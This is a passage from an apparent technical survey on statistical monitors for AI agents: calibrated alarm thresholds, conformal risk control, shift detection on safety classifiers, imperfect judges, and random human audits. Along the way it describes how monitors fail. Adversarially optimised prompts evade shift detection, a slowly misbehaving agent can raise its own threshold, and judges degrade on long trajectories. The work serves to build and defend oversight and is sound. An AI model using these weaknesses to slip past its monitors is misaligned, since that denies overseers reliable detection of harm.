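Most of the tests so far need a model of acceptable behaviour, such as one distribution, a limit on a rate or a neighbourhood of a chosen size. A designer who trusts none of these models can treat the monitor's evidence as an ordinary score and set the threshold from how high it normally goes in past acceptable runs. This threshold limits false alarms even if the likelihood ratio behind the score is wrong, as long as new acceptable runs resemble the old ones.

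### The highest score in each run

Sadhuka and colleagues set e-valuator's calibrated threshold from acceptable runs, and their proof works for any score. The designer records the highest score in each of n acceptable runs and uses the kth lowest of these maxima as the threshold. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as a new run's score exceeds it. A run sets off the alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so one number per run accounts for all the repeated checks, however strongly the scores within a run depend on one another.

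To choose k, let q be the score that a share α of acceptable runs exceed. Any threshold at or above q keeps the false-alarm rate within α. The kth lowest maximum can fall below q only if at least k of the n maxima do, and each does so with probability at most 1 − α. The probability of setting the threshold too low is therefore at most

P(Bin(n, 1 − α) ≥ k),

where Bin(n, 1 − α) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability 1 − α. The designer picks the smallest k that brings this down to δ, the accepted risk of an unlucky calibration set.

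Even the highest maximum, k = n, leaves a risk of (1 − α)ⁿ. The method therefore works only if

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For a 5% false-alarm limit with 95% confidence, this requires 59 acceptable runs. With 58, the risk of exceeding the limit is still 5.1%. At the same confidence, a 10% limit requires 29 runs and a 1% limit requires 299. With fewer runs than required, the algorithm sets the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

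The choice of score still affects power, and some scores are useless. The two-level judge in the running example flags 2% of an acceptable agent's steps, so 87% of acceptable runs with 100 steps contain a flag. The calibrated threshold would then be "flag", which no score can exceed. The likelihood ratio computed from the same flags is a better score. If the real flag rate is 3% instead of 2%, the evidence in long acceptable runs grows larger than the model predicts, and the calibrated threshold rises with it.

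Ties between coarse scores also reduce power. Gao shows that the false-alarm limit still holds when scores tie if the monitor raises an alarm only when a score is strictly above the threshold, but the actual false-alarm rate may then be far below the limit. This may be why a calibrated threshold on raw scores gave a false-alarm rate of only 12% against a 40% limit in Sadhuka and colleagues' HotpotQA test, where the judge wrote its probabilities as text.

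### A limit on average or with high confidence

A designer with fewer runs can settle for a weaker promise. Conformal risk control limits the false-alarm rate on average over all the calibration sets that the designer might have drawn. If m of the n calibration runs exceed the threshold, the rule is

(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Setting the threshold from example runs works because a new run is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. Nineteen runs are enough to keep the average false-alarm rate within 5%. But if the designer sets the threshold at the highest of the 19 runs' maximum scores, the resulting monitor has a 38% chance of a real false-alarm rate above 5%.

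The table compares the two methods for a 5% limit and scores without ties.

| Acceptable runs | Threshold for 95% confidence | Average false-alarm rate | Threshold for control on average | Average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | highest | 1.7% | 3rd highest | 5.0% |
| 93 | 2nd highest | 2.1% | 4th highest | 4.3% |
| 181 | 5th highest | 2.7% | 9th highest | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 39th highest | 3.9% | 50th highest | 5.0% |

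With 59 runs, control on average leaves a 43% chance that the real rate is above 5% and a 6% chance that it is above 10%. An operator who deploys only one monitor can't average out this variation, so the high-confidence version suits a safety monitor better. Control on average requires only that the runs be exchangeable, but the high-confidence version, as Gao points out, needs the stronger assumption that they are independent.

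Sadhuka and colleagues convert the high-confidence guarantee into a limit on the average rate by adding the two risks, α + δ. In their experiments, they give 90% of this limit to α and 10% to δ. With a limit of 5%, this split needs at least 116 successful runs.

### The null hypothesis that remains

The calibrated threshold still tests the null hypothesis that a new run comes from the same distribution as the acceptable calibration runs. This includes having the same mix of tasks, agent version, judge and run length. Ville's inequality bounds the false alarm probability over a run of any length, but a calibrated threshold gives no such guarantee for runs longer than the calibration runs. If the calibration runs last 50 steps and the deployed runs last 500, each new run has ten times as many chances to exceed the threshold.

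Many experiments are designed so that this null is true. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) notes that shuffling a dataset makes it exchangeable. Sadhuka and colleagues split their runs at random, so their calibration and test runs also differed only by chance. Their results confirm that the algorithm works as proved, but cannot show whether a threshold remains valid on new tasks.

### A single threshold on the judge's score

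In July 2026, Schirmer and colleagues compared e-valuator with a simpler monitor that applies one calibrated threshold to the judge's raw score. They set the threshold once by conformal risk control and once with high confidence, using a somewhat looser bound than the binomial one.

Besides the MATH problems, the experiments used two datasets of harmful exchanges. The Anthropic Red Teaming data contain conversations in which people tried to make a language model misbehave. Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, scored each turn. FineHarm consists of single exchanges, and a small model trained for this dataset scored them word by word.

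Both single-threshold monitors kept false alarms within their limits on all three datasets. On MATH, they flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average, much earlier than e-valuator did. The version that controls false alarms on average caught more wrong solutions than the high-confidence version, as expected from its lower alarm threshold. The calibrated e-valuator had the highest power on the red-teaming conversations, while the single-threshold monitors had the highest power on FineHarm.

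The choice of judge affected power more than the choice of monitor did. Power was close to 100% on FineHarm, where the judge was trained for the task, and stayed below 80% on the red-teaming data. Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the reward model on MATH with a signal that needs no extra model, the probability that the language model gave to its own least likely word in each step. This lowered power from over 90% to around 50% at a false-alarm limit of about 30%.

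Sadhuka and colleagues' opposite finding about speed also held on MATH. At a 30% limit, e-valuator stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while every alternative needed at least 6.8. A single threshold ignores how scores normally change during a run. If a judge's scores are always uncertain at step 1, when there is little to evaluate, the threshold has to allow for the same uncertainty at step 30.

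### Certified thresholds that failed on new tasks

Gao's audit of activation monitors, published in October 2026, used the high-confidence method on four tests. One test involved recognising high-stakes requests, and another involved predicting whether a model would refuse a request. The other two involved monitoring agents on AgentDojo and on ST-WebAgentBench, which tests browser agents in business software. The table gives the results of the main activation monitor in each test.

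| Test | Acceptable calibration cases | Real false-alarm rate at a 5% limit | At a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Refusals | 372 | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0% | 18.7% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | no threshold | no threshold |

On AgentDojo, the threshold for the 10% limit was the fifth-highest of 100 maxima, and the calculated 95% upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate was 8.9%. The rate in the test was 18.7%. It was 20.0% for a monitor that used only visible information and for one that combined both sources. Gao kept the user tasks in the calibration set separate from those in the test set, which a random split would not have done. As described earlier, chance is a poor explanation for the excess, and Gao concludes that the two sets came from different distributions. The calibration cases may also have been less informative than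 100 independent ones, because cases that share a user task are probably similar.

On ST-WebAgentBench, 23 calibration cases were too few to guarantee either false-alarm limit. Even setting the threshold at the highest of the 23 maximum scores would only limit the false-alarm rate to 12.2% at 95% confidence. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, which Gao reports as an abstention rather than a false-alarm rate of zero. Its activation scores still ranked an unsafe case above a safe one in about 87% of random pairs.

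The samples are small throughout. The AgentDojo rate of 18.7% has a 95% confidence interval from 10.6% to 29.3%. That test contained 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance, so Gao labels the test's support insufficient. Both agent tests used one layer of one small model, and AgentDojo covered a single type of attack. The audit shows that a certified threshold can fail on new tasks, but Gao does not use it to estimate how often this happens.

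### What a false alarm is counted against

Each AgentDojo case in Gao's main analysis consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm. He chose this unit to represent a system that retries its tasks. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one in ten is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1%.

If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a task is 22.6% for five attempts and 64.2% for twenty. Without independence, the rate for ten attempts can range from 5%, if the same tasks always cause the alarms, to 50%, if no two alarms fall on the same task. The false-alarm rate per attempt therefore does not determine the rate per task. The same applies to steps within a run, so anyone giving a guarantee has to state whether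 it applies per step, per run or per task.

The designer can calibrate on any of these units, provided that they take the maximum over the whole unit. To limit false alarms to 5% per task, the designer needs 59 acceptable tasks with ten attempts each, or 590 attempts. Calibrating on single attempts instead requires a limit of 0.51% per attempt, which takes 585 independent attempts. The two methods need nearly the same number of attempts, but calibrating on whole tasks remains valid when attempts at the same task are correlated.

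The choice of unit also changed the false-alarm rate. When Gao recalibrated the visible-information monitor for one attempt per task, the rate at the 10% limit was 8.8%, compared with 20.0% for ten attempts per task. But with single attempts, only four of the ten random seeds left enough acceptable cases to set a threshold for the 5% limit.

The same problem arises when a designer calibrates on violations to limit missed harm. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes a method that divides the permitted miss rate among the steps of a run. For a 5% limit over 20 steps, each step gets 0.25%, and conformal risk control needs at least 399 violations to certify that rate. Calibrating on whole runs avoids the division, so 19 unsafe runs are enough. When there are too few violations, the safe default is to block everything. In Ray's test of 23 judges, each calibration set held 17 or 18 of the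 35 violations, fewer than the 19 needed for a 5% limit, and every judge's rule blocked all actions.

Calibration runs recorded without blocking may misrepresent what an agent does when it retries after a block. A monitor that silently watches a run cannot affect it before the first alarm, so these runs are a fair guide to that alarm. But a blocked agent may try something that it would never have done otherwise. Ray reran 389 tasks with and without a small model that could block an agent's actions. The blocks prevented 34 successful attacks, but five attacks succeeded only when the blocking model was active. A more lenient model prevented 29 successful attacks, but 22 succeeded only when it was active.

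### Testing whether new runs still resemble the old ones

A calibrated threshold assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, which is partly testable. If they are, their ranks among the earlier runs are evenly spread, and the rank test described earlier can check for departures. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents such a test as a way to detect any failure of exchangeability, such as a sudden change. According to *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019), all known methods for testing exchangeability as data arrive rely on conformal martingales, the betting scores built from these ranks.

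The evidence shrinks while the agent behaves normally, which can delay a later alarm. With the betting rule ½p^(−½), the logarithm of the evidence falls by about 0.19 per run under exchangeability. After 100 normal runs it is near −19, so it has to rise by 22 instead of 3 to reach log 20, which takes about seven times as long. Vovk also describes versions that avoid this delay, based on CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, two classical methods for detecting changes. These versions limit how often false alarms occur, but not the probability that one ever occurs.

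Even a well-designed test can react only after some false alarms have accumulated. In the earlier example, security work grew from a tenth to half of the coding agent's tasks, which raised the monitor's false-alarm rate from 5% to 17%. A shift test that knew both rates would multiply its evidence by 0.17/0.05 = 3.4 after a run with an alarm and by 0.83/0.95 ≈ 0.87 after a run without one. The evidence would take at least 31 runs on average to reach 20. About five of those runs would already have caused false alarms, which the test could explain afterwards but not prevent.

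A designer should also rank deployment runs against the calibration runs from the start. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, conformal martingales did not grow on a stream that was exchangeable in itself, even though its distribution differed harmfully from the one on which the model was developed. In another setting, the martingales could detect the change, but a large fraction still missed it.

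*WATCH* mentions that the monitor can either keep the calibration set fixed or add each new run to it. Adding new runs preserves the martingale property, but after the agent's behaviour changes, the new runs gradually become part of the reference, so the evidence eventually stops growing. A fixed set avoids this but weakens the proof, because if the set happens to contain unusually low scores, every later p-value is slightly too small and the same error enters the evidence at every step.

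### Shift detection for safety classifiers

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested shift alarms on four classifiers that score prompts for harmfulness. The main detector compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference, at any score, between the shares of the two samples that lie below that score. Leong set the alarm threshold from the highest values this distance reached in 50 streams without a shift.

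Each of 800 simulated streams had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or published jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change raised no alarm. By this standard, the detector succeeded in 86.8% of streams. With the smaller window, it needed about 40 prompts on average to detect a change. All the failures were due to alarms before the change or in the matching stream, not missed shifts. The false-alarm rate ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% depending on the classifier.

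The shifts in these streams were easier to detect than most real changes, because nearly all the new prompts were harmful and all the old ones were harmless. In a simulation with a partial change, the detector caught 80% of the shifts only when at least 20% of the traffic came from the new source. A new type of task that made up a tenth of an agent's work could go unnoticed for a long time.

The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that nothing has changed. Leong tested 22 prompts that an attacker had optimised until one of the classifiers scored them as safe. The detector monitoring that classifier's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 streams because the attack had made most of the scores look normal.

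After an alarm, Leong's system tries to adapt without new labels. It trains a second classifier to tell old prompts from new ones, and uses it to weight each calibration example by how much more common such prompts have become. It then recalculates the threshold, aiming for the original classifier's answer, which may contain more than one label, to include the correct label 90% of the time.

This adaptation step failed for three of the four classifiers on all three types of shift tested. The second classifier, used to tell old examples from new ones, had hundreds or thousands of numbers per prompt and only 300 calibration examples, so it separated the two groups perfectly. Every old example then got the same minimum weight, so the weighting had no effect. The system gave no sign of the failure. For Llama Guard on paraphrased prompts, the share of correct answers had fallen from 89% to 17.5%,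 and adaptation raised it to only 19%. The remaining classifier recovered substantially on two types of shift but gained just two percentage points on the third.

Compressing each prompt's representation to 32 numbers fixed the weights for two of the failed classifiers on the published jailbreaks, and raised Llama Guard's share from 55.5% to 88.5%. Leong warns that the experiment changes both the kinds of prompts and which label is correct, because all the calibration examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful. Reweighting old examples is designed to handle only the first change.

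### When the tasks have changed and the agent has not

An alarm alone does not show whether a shift in scores came from the tasks, the agent or the judge. Leong measured the effect of changing only the harmless traffic. The detector's false-alarm rate was 4.3% on benign prompts from a single source and 23.4% on a benign mixture that included ordinary chat, code and creative writing. Resetting the threshold on a sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. The experiment had already excluded prompts that the classifier scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative writing, so unfiltered traffic might have caused a larger increase.

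An operator can narrow down the cause of unusual scores by giving the new tasks to an earlier, trusted version of the agent and scoring both versions with the same judge. If the trusted version gets the same unusual scores, the new tasks are enough to explain them, but the behaviour may still be unacceptable. An agent that has only edited documentation may have had no opportunity to misuse a password, and could misuse one when first given security work. Both versions would then misbehave in the same way, and the comparison would find no difference.

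If reviewers confirm that the work is acceptable, the operator can reweight the calibration runs to match the new mix of tasks. Suppose 10 of 100 accepted runs were security work, and such work now makes up half of all runs. Each security run gets a weight of 5 and each routine run 0.56. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the 100 weighted runs are equivalent to about 36 equally weighted ones, fewer than the 59 that a 5% limit requires. If the calibration set contained no security work, reweighting could not help, and the operator would have to collect new runs.

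Leong suggests updating the reference sample with recent traffic when harmless work changes slowly, and recommends using shift alarms to prompt human triage. But if the operator of an agent monitor adds recent runs to the calibration set without reviewing them, an agent whose misbehaviour increases slowly will raise its own threshold.

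## When acceptable behaviour is measured by an imperfect judge

Human reviewers cannot read every run, so a harm-rate monitor usually counts the runs that a judge labels as harmful. Its null hypothesis is then about judged harm, and an agent can violate it without doing more harm than before.

Write θ for the true share of runs that violate the operator's rules. The judge's sensitivity is the share of true violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable runs that it passes. The judged violation rate is

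sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

If the true violation rate θ is 1%, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 0.9% + 1.98% = 2.88% of runs as violations. More than two thirds of these flags are false, because acceptable runs are so much more common than harmful ones. Real monitors also raise many false alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream safety monitors were on safe trajectories.

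Suppose the operator tolerates a true violation rate θ of up to 2%. The judged rate at that limit is 3.76%, so the designer tests the null "the judged rate is at most 3.76%". This is equivalent to the null "θ is at most 2%" as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. If the agent then moves to longer tasks, and the judge's specificity falls to 96% on them, the judged rate rises to 4.86% although θ is still 1%. With enough runs, the monitor will raise an alarm about an agent whose true violation rate is half the permitted rate. For this agent, a fall in specificity from 98% to 97.1% is enough to bring the judged rate to the 3.76% limit.

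When the judge loses sensitivity, the monitor can miss harm instead. If the judge catches only 40% of violations and its specificity is 0.98, an agent that causes harm in 4% of its runs has a judged rate of 3.52%. This rate is within the limit, so a valid test of the judged rate will raise an alarm with probability at most α.

### How much a judge's errors vary

Researchers have measured larger changes than these. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a language model that saw only the agent's final reply flagged between 0% and 76% of clean runs, depending on the scenario. A judge told to check each step flagged none of 100 clean runs, though the test covered only one artificial testbed and two local models. More context does not always help. The judge in *SafetyDrift* (2026) wrongly flagged 38.2% of safe runs when it saw single steps and 47.1% when it also saw a three-step window, although the samples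 were so small that chance could explain the difference.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) reports that automatic judges become sharply less accurate on trajectories longer than 32,000 tokens, where several did worse than chance. The judges also often failed to penalise a final safety violation that followed a series of harmless turns.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027; released November 2026) cites a similar pattern in *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a set of over 1,300 web-agent trajectories with expert labels. Three judges recognised 84%, 88% and 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third of trajectories, but only 18%, 36% and 48% among the longest third. These figures come from an earlier analysis that Ameur and colleagues did not rerun, and they do not show that length caused the drop. The judges became less sensitive to success.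 For a monitor that flags failed runs, this is a loss of specificity, because the share of successful runs judged as failures rises from 12–16% to 52–82%.

### Carrying a correction from one agent to another

If the designer knows the judge's error rates, solving the formula for θ removes their effect. Write s₀ and t₀ for the sensitivity and specificity in the calibration set. The corrected rate is

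(judged rate + t₀ − 1) / (s₀ + t₀ − 1).

A judged rate of 2.88% then gives back 1%. The correction goes wrong when the judge's average sensitivity and specificity on the deployed agent, s and t, differ from s₀ and t₀. Ameur and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the corrected rate is off by

[θ(s − s₀) + (1 − θ)(t₀ − t)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1),

which they call transport bias. In the running example this is 0.99 × 0.02/0.88, or 2.25 percentage points, so the corrected violation rate is 3.25% instead of 1%. The divisor measures how well the judge separates good runs from bad ones, and a weak judge therefore magnifies the bias. The two terms in the numerator can also cancel, in which case the correction works by luck.

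This bias can arise even when the judge has no information about which agent it is evaluating. Ameur and colleagues assume that the judge's errors depend only on the true outcome and on features of the trajectory, such as length, and the bias arises because agents produce different trajectories. They tested the correction on a partly simulated benchmark with four agents, using the exact error rates for the calibration population. Its largest bias was 24.5 percentage points. Its nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions.

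*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) shows that the problem also occurs with real agents. The study used fixed judges to assess patches from 35 coding agents on 250 human-screened software issues from SWE-bench Verified. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted between 2% and 69% of failed patches, depending on the agent. On the same issues, judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. A monitor could therefore miss a larger share of failures after an agent is upgraded, even if the judge stays the same.

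Li corrected a new agent version's judged score using the judge's error rates on the old version. The correction raised the average error in comparing the two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of 60 comparisons worse. Sampling noise, which the small divisor also magnifies, caused part of the increase, but the increase was much smaller with simulated judges whose errors did not depend on the agent.

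The judge can also change, for instance when its provider updates the model. Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled examples and runs a separate e-process on the gap between its scores and the labels. This method detected a silent version change in all 60 runs. But the fixed examples never include the agent's new trajectories, so, as Jiapeng Li points out, the method can show that the judge is stable without showing that it is accurate on those trajectories.

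### Repairs that still depend on the judge

A designer could measure the judge's error rates separately for each kind of trajectory. Ameur and colleagues tried this in a simulation with 48 kinds, defined by length, task family and number of tool calls. With 600 labelled runs, the kinds with at least five labels for each outcome covered only 21% of the new agent's runs. The average error in the success rate was 18.8 percentage points. With 4,800 labelled runs, the error was still 7.7 points.

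Taking a majority vote over repeated calls to the same judge can make errors more common. If the judge recognises a certain kind of success only 36% of the time, a majority vote over three independent calls recognises it 30% of the time. With three different judges, one can in principle estimate each judge's error rate from how often they agree, without human labels, but only if their errors are independent given the true outcome and the trajectory's features. Models that share training data or a common base may well make the same mistakes. In simulations, the average error of this method rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points as the dependence between judges grew.

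### Random audits by human reviewers

Ameur and colleagues recommend a random audit whenever there is budget for human review. This audit can be applied to a monitor for violations.

1. After the judge has read a run, the monitor sets φ, the probability of sending that run to a human reviewer. It may choose a higher φ for suspicious runs, but φ must never fall below a fixed minimum above zero.
2. A random draw with probability φ decides whether the reviewer sees the run. If so, the reviewer records Y = 1 for a violation and Y = 0 otherwise.
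3. The monitor computes a corrected score, W = m + (R/φ)(Y − m). Here R is 1 for a reviewed run and 0 for any other, and m is the monitor's prediction of the probability of a violation, based on the judge's verdict and earlier reviews.
4. The monitor multiplies its evidence by 1 + λ(W − θ₀), where θ₀ is the permitted violation rate and λ is a positive number chosen before the run.

Dividing by φ is called inverse-probability weighting. A reviewed run with φ = 10% counts ten times, because it stands in for about nine similar runs that nobody reviewed. Suppose the run is harmless and m is 1%. W is 0.01 in the nine cases out of ten where the reviewer does not see the run, and 0.01 − 0.01/0.1 = −0.09 in the one case where the reviewer does. The average is 0, which is the correct label. If an error by the judge had raised m to 50%, the two values would be 0.5 and −4.5, and the average would still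 be 0. For a harmful run, the average is 1 whatever m is.

The average of W is therefore the true violation rate, however bad the judge is. If that rate is at most θ₀, the multiplier averages at most 1. The evidence is then a test supermartingale, provided λ is small enough that the multiplier never goes negative. Keeping λ below the minimum φ is always enough. Ville's inequality then limits the probability of a false alarm to α.

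This argument uses the review probabilities, which the operator sets, and requires no assumption about the judge's error rates. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a related method, which also allows the review probabilities to depend on everything observed so far.

The judge still affects how quickly the monitor detects excess harm. Suppose the limit is 2%, the agent actually causes harm in 5% of its runs, and α is 5%. For simplicity, the monitor sets m to zero, so W is never negative and λ can be larger than the minimum φ. The table uses the best fixed λ for each row.

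| Runs that reviewers see | Share reviewed | Average runs to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | at least 184 |
| All flagged runs and 10% of the rest, judge with sensitivity 0.90 | 16% | at least 228 |
| All flagged runs and 10% of the rest, judge with sensitivity 0.40 | 14% | at least 833 |
| A random sample, without a judge | 16% | at least 1,196 |

A good judge saves most of the reviewing and delays the alarm only slightly. The delay is longer with a poor judge, but the false-alarm limit is 5% in every row.

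On the benchmark where the fixed correction failed, Ameur and colleagues found that estimates from random audits had a maximum bias below 0.003, and their confidence intervals contained the true rate about 94% to 95% of the time. In the simulation with 48 kinds of trajectory, reviewing a random 12% of runs kept the average error at about 2 points.

### Looking at the audit after every run

An ordinary confidence interval from audited data, like a p-value, loses its error guarantee if an analyst keeps recalculating it. Ameur and colleagues instead bet, for every possible value θ₀, both that the true rate is above θ₀ and that it is below. At each point in the monitoring, the values against which the evidence has not reached 1/α form an interval. The series of intervals is called a confidence sequence, and with probability at least 1 − α, all of them contain the true rate. A monitor can raise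 an alarm when the lower end of the interval rises above the permitted rate.

Ordinary 95% confidence intervals and a confidence sequence were compared on 200 simulated streams, with both recalculated after every run, up to 3,000 runs. The ordinary intervals contained the true rate at every recalculation in only 53.5% of streams, while the confidence sequence did so in 99.5%. The confidence sequence was wider on average at the final recalculation, so a monitor that uses it needs more evidence to detect a real change.

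### What an audit still assumes

The reviewers' labels must be right, because otherwise the formula for the judged rate applies to the reviewers too. Reviewers who catch 90% of violations and wrongly condemn 2% of acceptable runs would report a violation rate of 2.88% for an agent whose true rate is 1%, and the audit would reproduce that error. Jiapeng Li reports that two experts agreed on only 89.3% of the 84 *AgentRewardBench* trajectories they both labelled. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that error rates measured against fallible labels describe the judge's agreement with the annotator, not its accuracy. Known human error rates allow a correction, but only if the human's and the judge's mistakes are independent given the true label.

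The proof behind the confidence sequence also requires the chance of a violation to be the same at each run, given everything that happened before. This suits one unchanged agent working on independently drawn tasks. It rules out mid-stream updates to the agent and groups of related tasks that succeed or fail together. The one-sided test above requires only that the chance of a violation never exceeds θ₀.

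Finally, the draws have to be random in practice. If reviewers skip the longest trajectories because they are tedious, the real review probability for those trajectories is lower than the φ in the formula, and the weights no longer correct for uneven selection.

### A few labels and many predictions

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, build on Podkopaev and Ramdas's test of a harm rate with a tolerance. Their monitor receives a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones in each round. A second model predicts the missing labels, and the monitor estimates the risk in that round as

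η × (average predicted loss on the unlabelled examples) + average of (true loss − η × predicted loss) on the labelled examples.

The second term removes the predictor's bias. If the predictor overstates the loss by ten points on both sets, the error is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels on average. η determines how much the estimate relies on predictions, and the monitor may choose it using data from earlier rounds.

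The resulting false-alarm guarantee, which Zhang and colleagues describe as assumption-free, holds for any predictor and any pattern of change over time. However, it requires a bounded loss and at least one labelled example per round, drawn from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones. User complaints would not qualify as labelled examples, because people complain mostly about failures.

In one experiment, a small language model answered questions, and each round provided one labelled and 15 unlabelled examples for monitoring it. Harder questions began at round 200, and the true risk passed its limit at round 280. A monitor that used only the labelled examples raised the alarm at about round 530. The table gives the average alarm time with three of the predictors tested, from weakest to strongest.

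| Predictor | η fixed at 1 | η learned from earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With the weakest predictor and a fixed η, using the predictions gave almost no improvement over using the labels alone. In a separate test without a harmful shift, the false-alarm rate stayed below its target at every round.

A poor predictor can slow detection down. Suppose the true and predicted losses are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. With 15 predictions per label and η = 1, the predictions reduce the variance of the estimate only if the correlation between the two losses is above 0.53. They also widen the estimate's range, which the monitor's confidence bound has to allow for. Zhang and colleagues show that detection becomes faster only when the reduction in variance outweighs the effect of this wider range. Learning η from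 earlier rounds lets the monitor mostly ignore a predictor that has been uninformative.

### Monitoring without labels

Sometimes no labels arrive after deployment. For this case, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to estimate the size of the deployed model's errors. They use labelled data to choose a threshold that separates large errors from small ones, then count how often the estimated error exceeds it during deployment. The error estimator only has to rank most cases correctly, which is easier than predicting each error's exact size.

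False positives here are cases with a high estimated error but a low true one. The method limits false alarms under the assumption that the average share of false positives among all cases so far never exceeds their share in the source data.

For the judge in the running example, false positives make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ), or 1.98%, of runs. Subtracting this from the judged rate of 2.88% leaves 0.9%, a safe lower bound on the true rate of 1%. If specificity falls to 0.96, false positives double to 3.96% of runs and the judged rate rises to 4.86%. The monitor has no labels with which to detect the change, so it still subtracts 1.98%. This gives a supposed lower bound of 2.88%, which is above the true rate, and the monitor raises a false alarm once it has seen enough runs.

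In their experiments, Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held only about half the time. When it failed, the excess was often below one percentage point, which they consider small compared with their false-alarm limit of 20%. But the two numbers measure different things. An excess of one point matters little if the monitor is meant to detect a large rise in errors, but it is the whole increase allowed by an operator who expects 1% harm and permits 2%.

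The method worked fairly well even with poor error estimators. On four datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals, the estimators explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the true errors. The method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler method, which averaged the estimated errors as though they were real, detected 67% of the shifts, but 41% of its alarms were false. On US census data from different states and years, the first method detected 48% of harmful shifts and the simpler one detected 1%.

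None of these tests involved agents. The researchers created most of the shifts by bringing back groups of cases they had removed from the training data, so the first model really did make more errors on them. Amoukou and colleagues argue that a large rise in false positives would require a shift towards cases whose true error is low but whose estimated error is high. The coding agent's move to security work is such a shift, because the port scans and exploits its operator requested are harmless but the judge rates them as suspicious.
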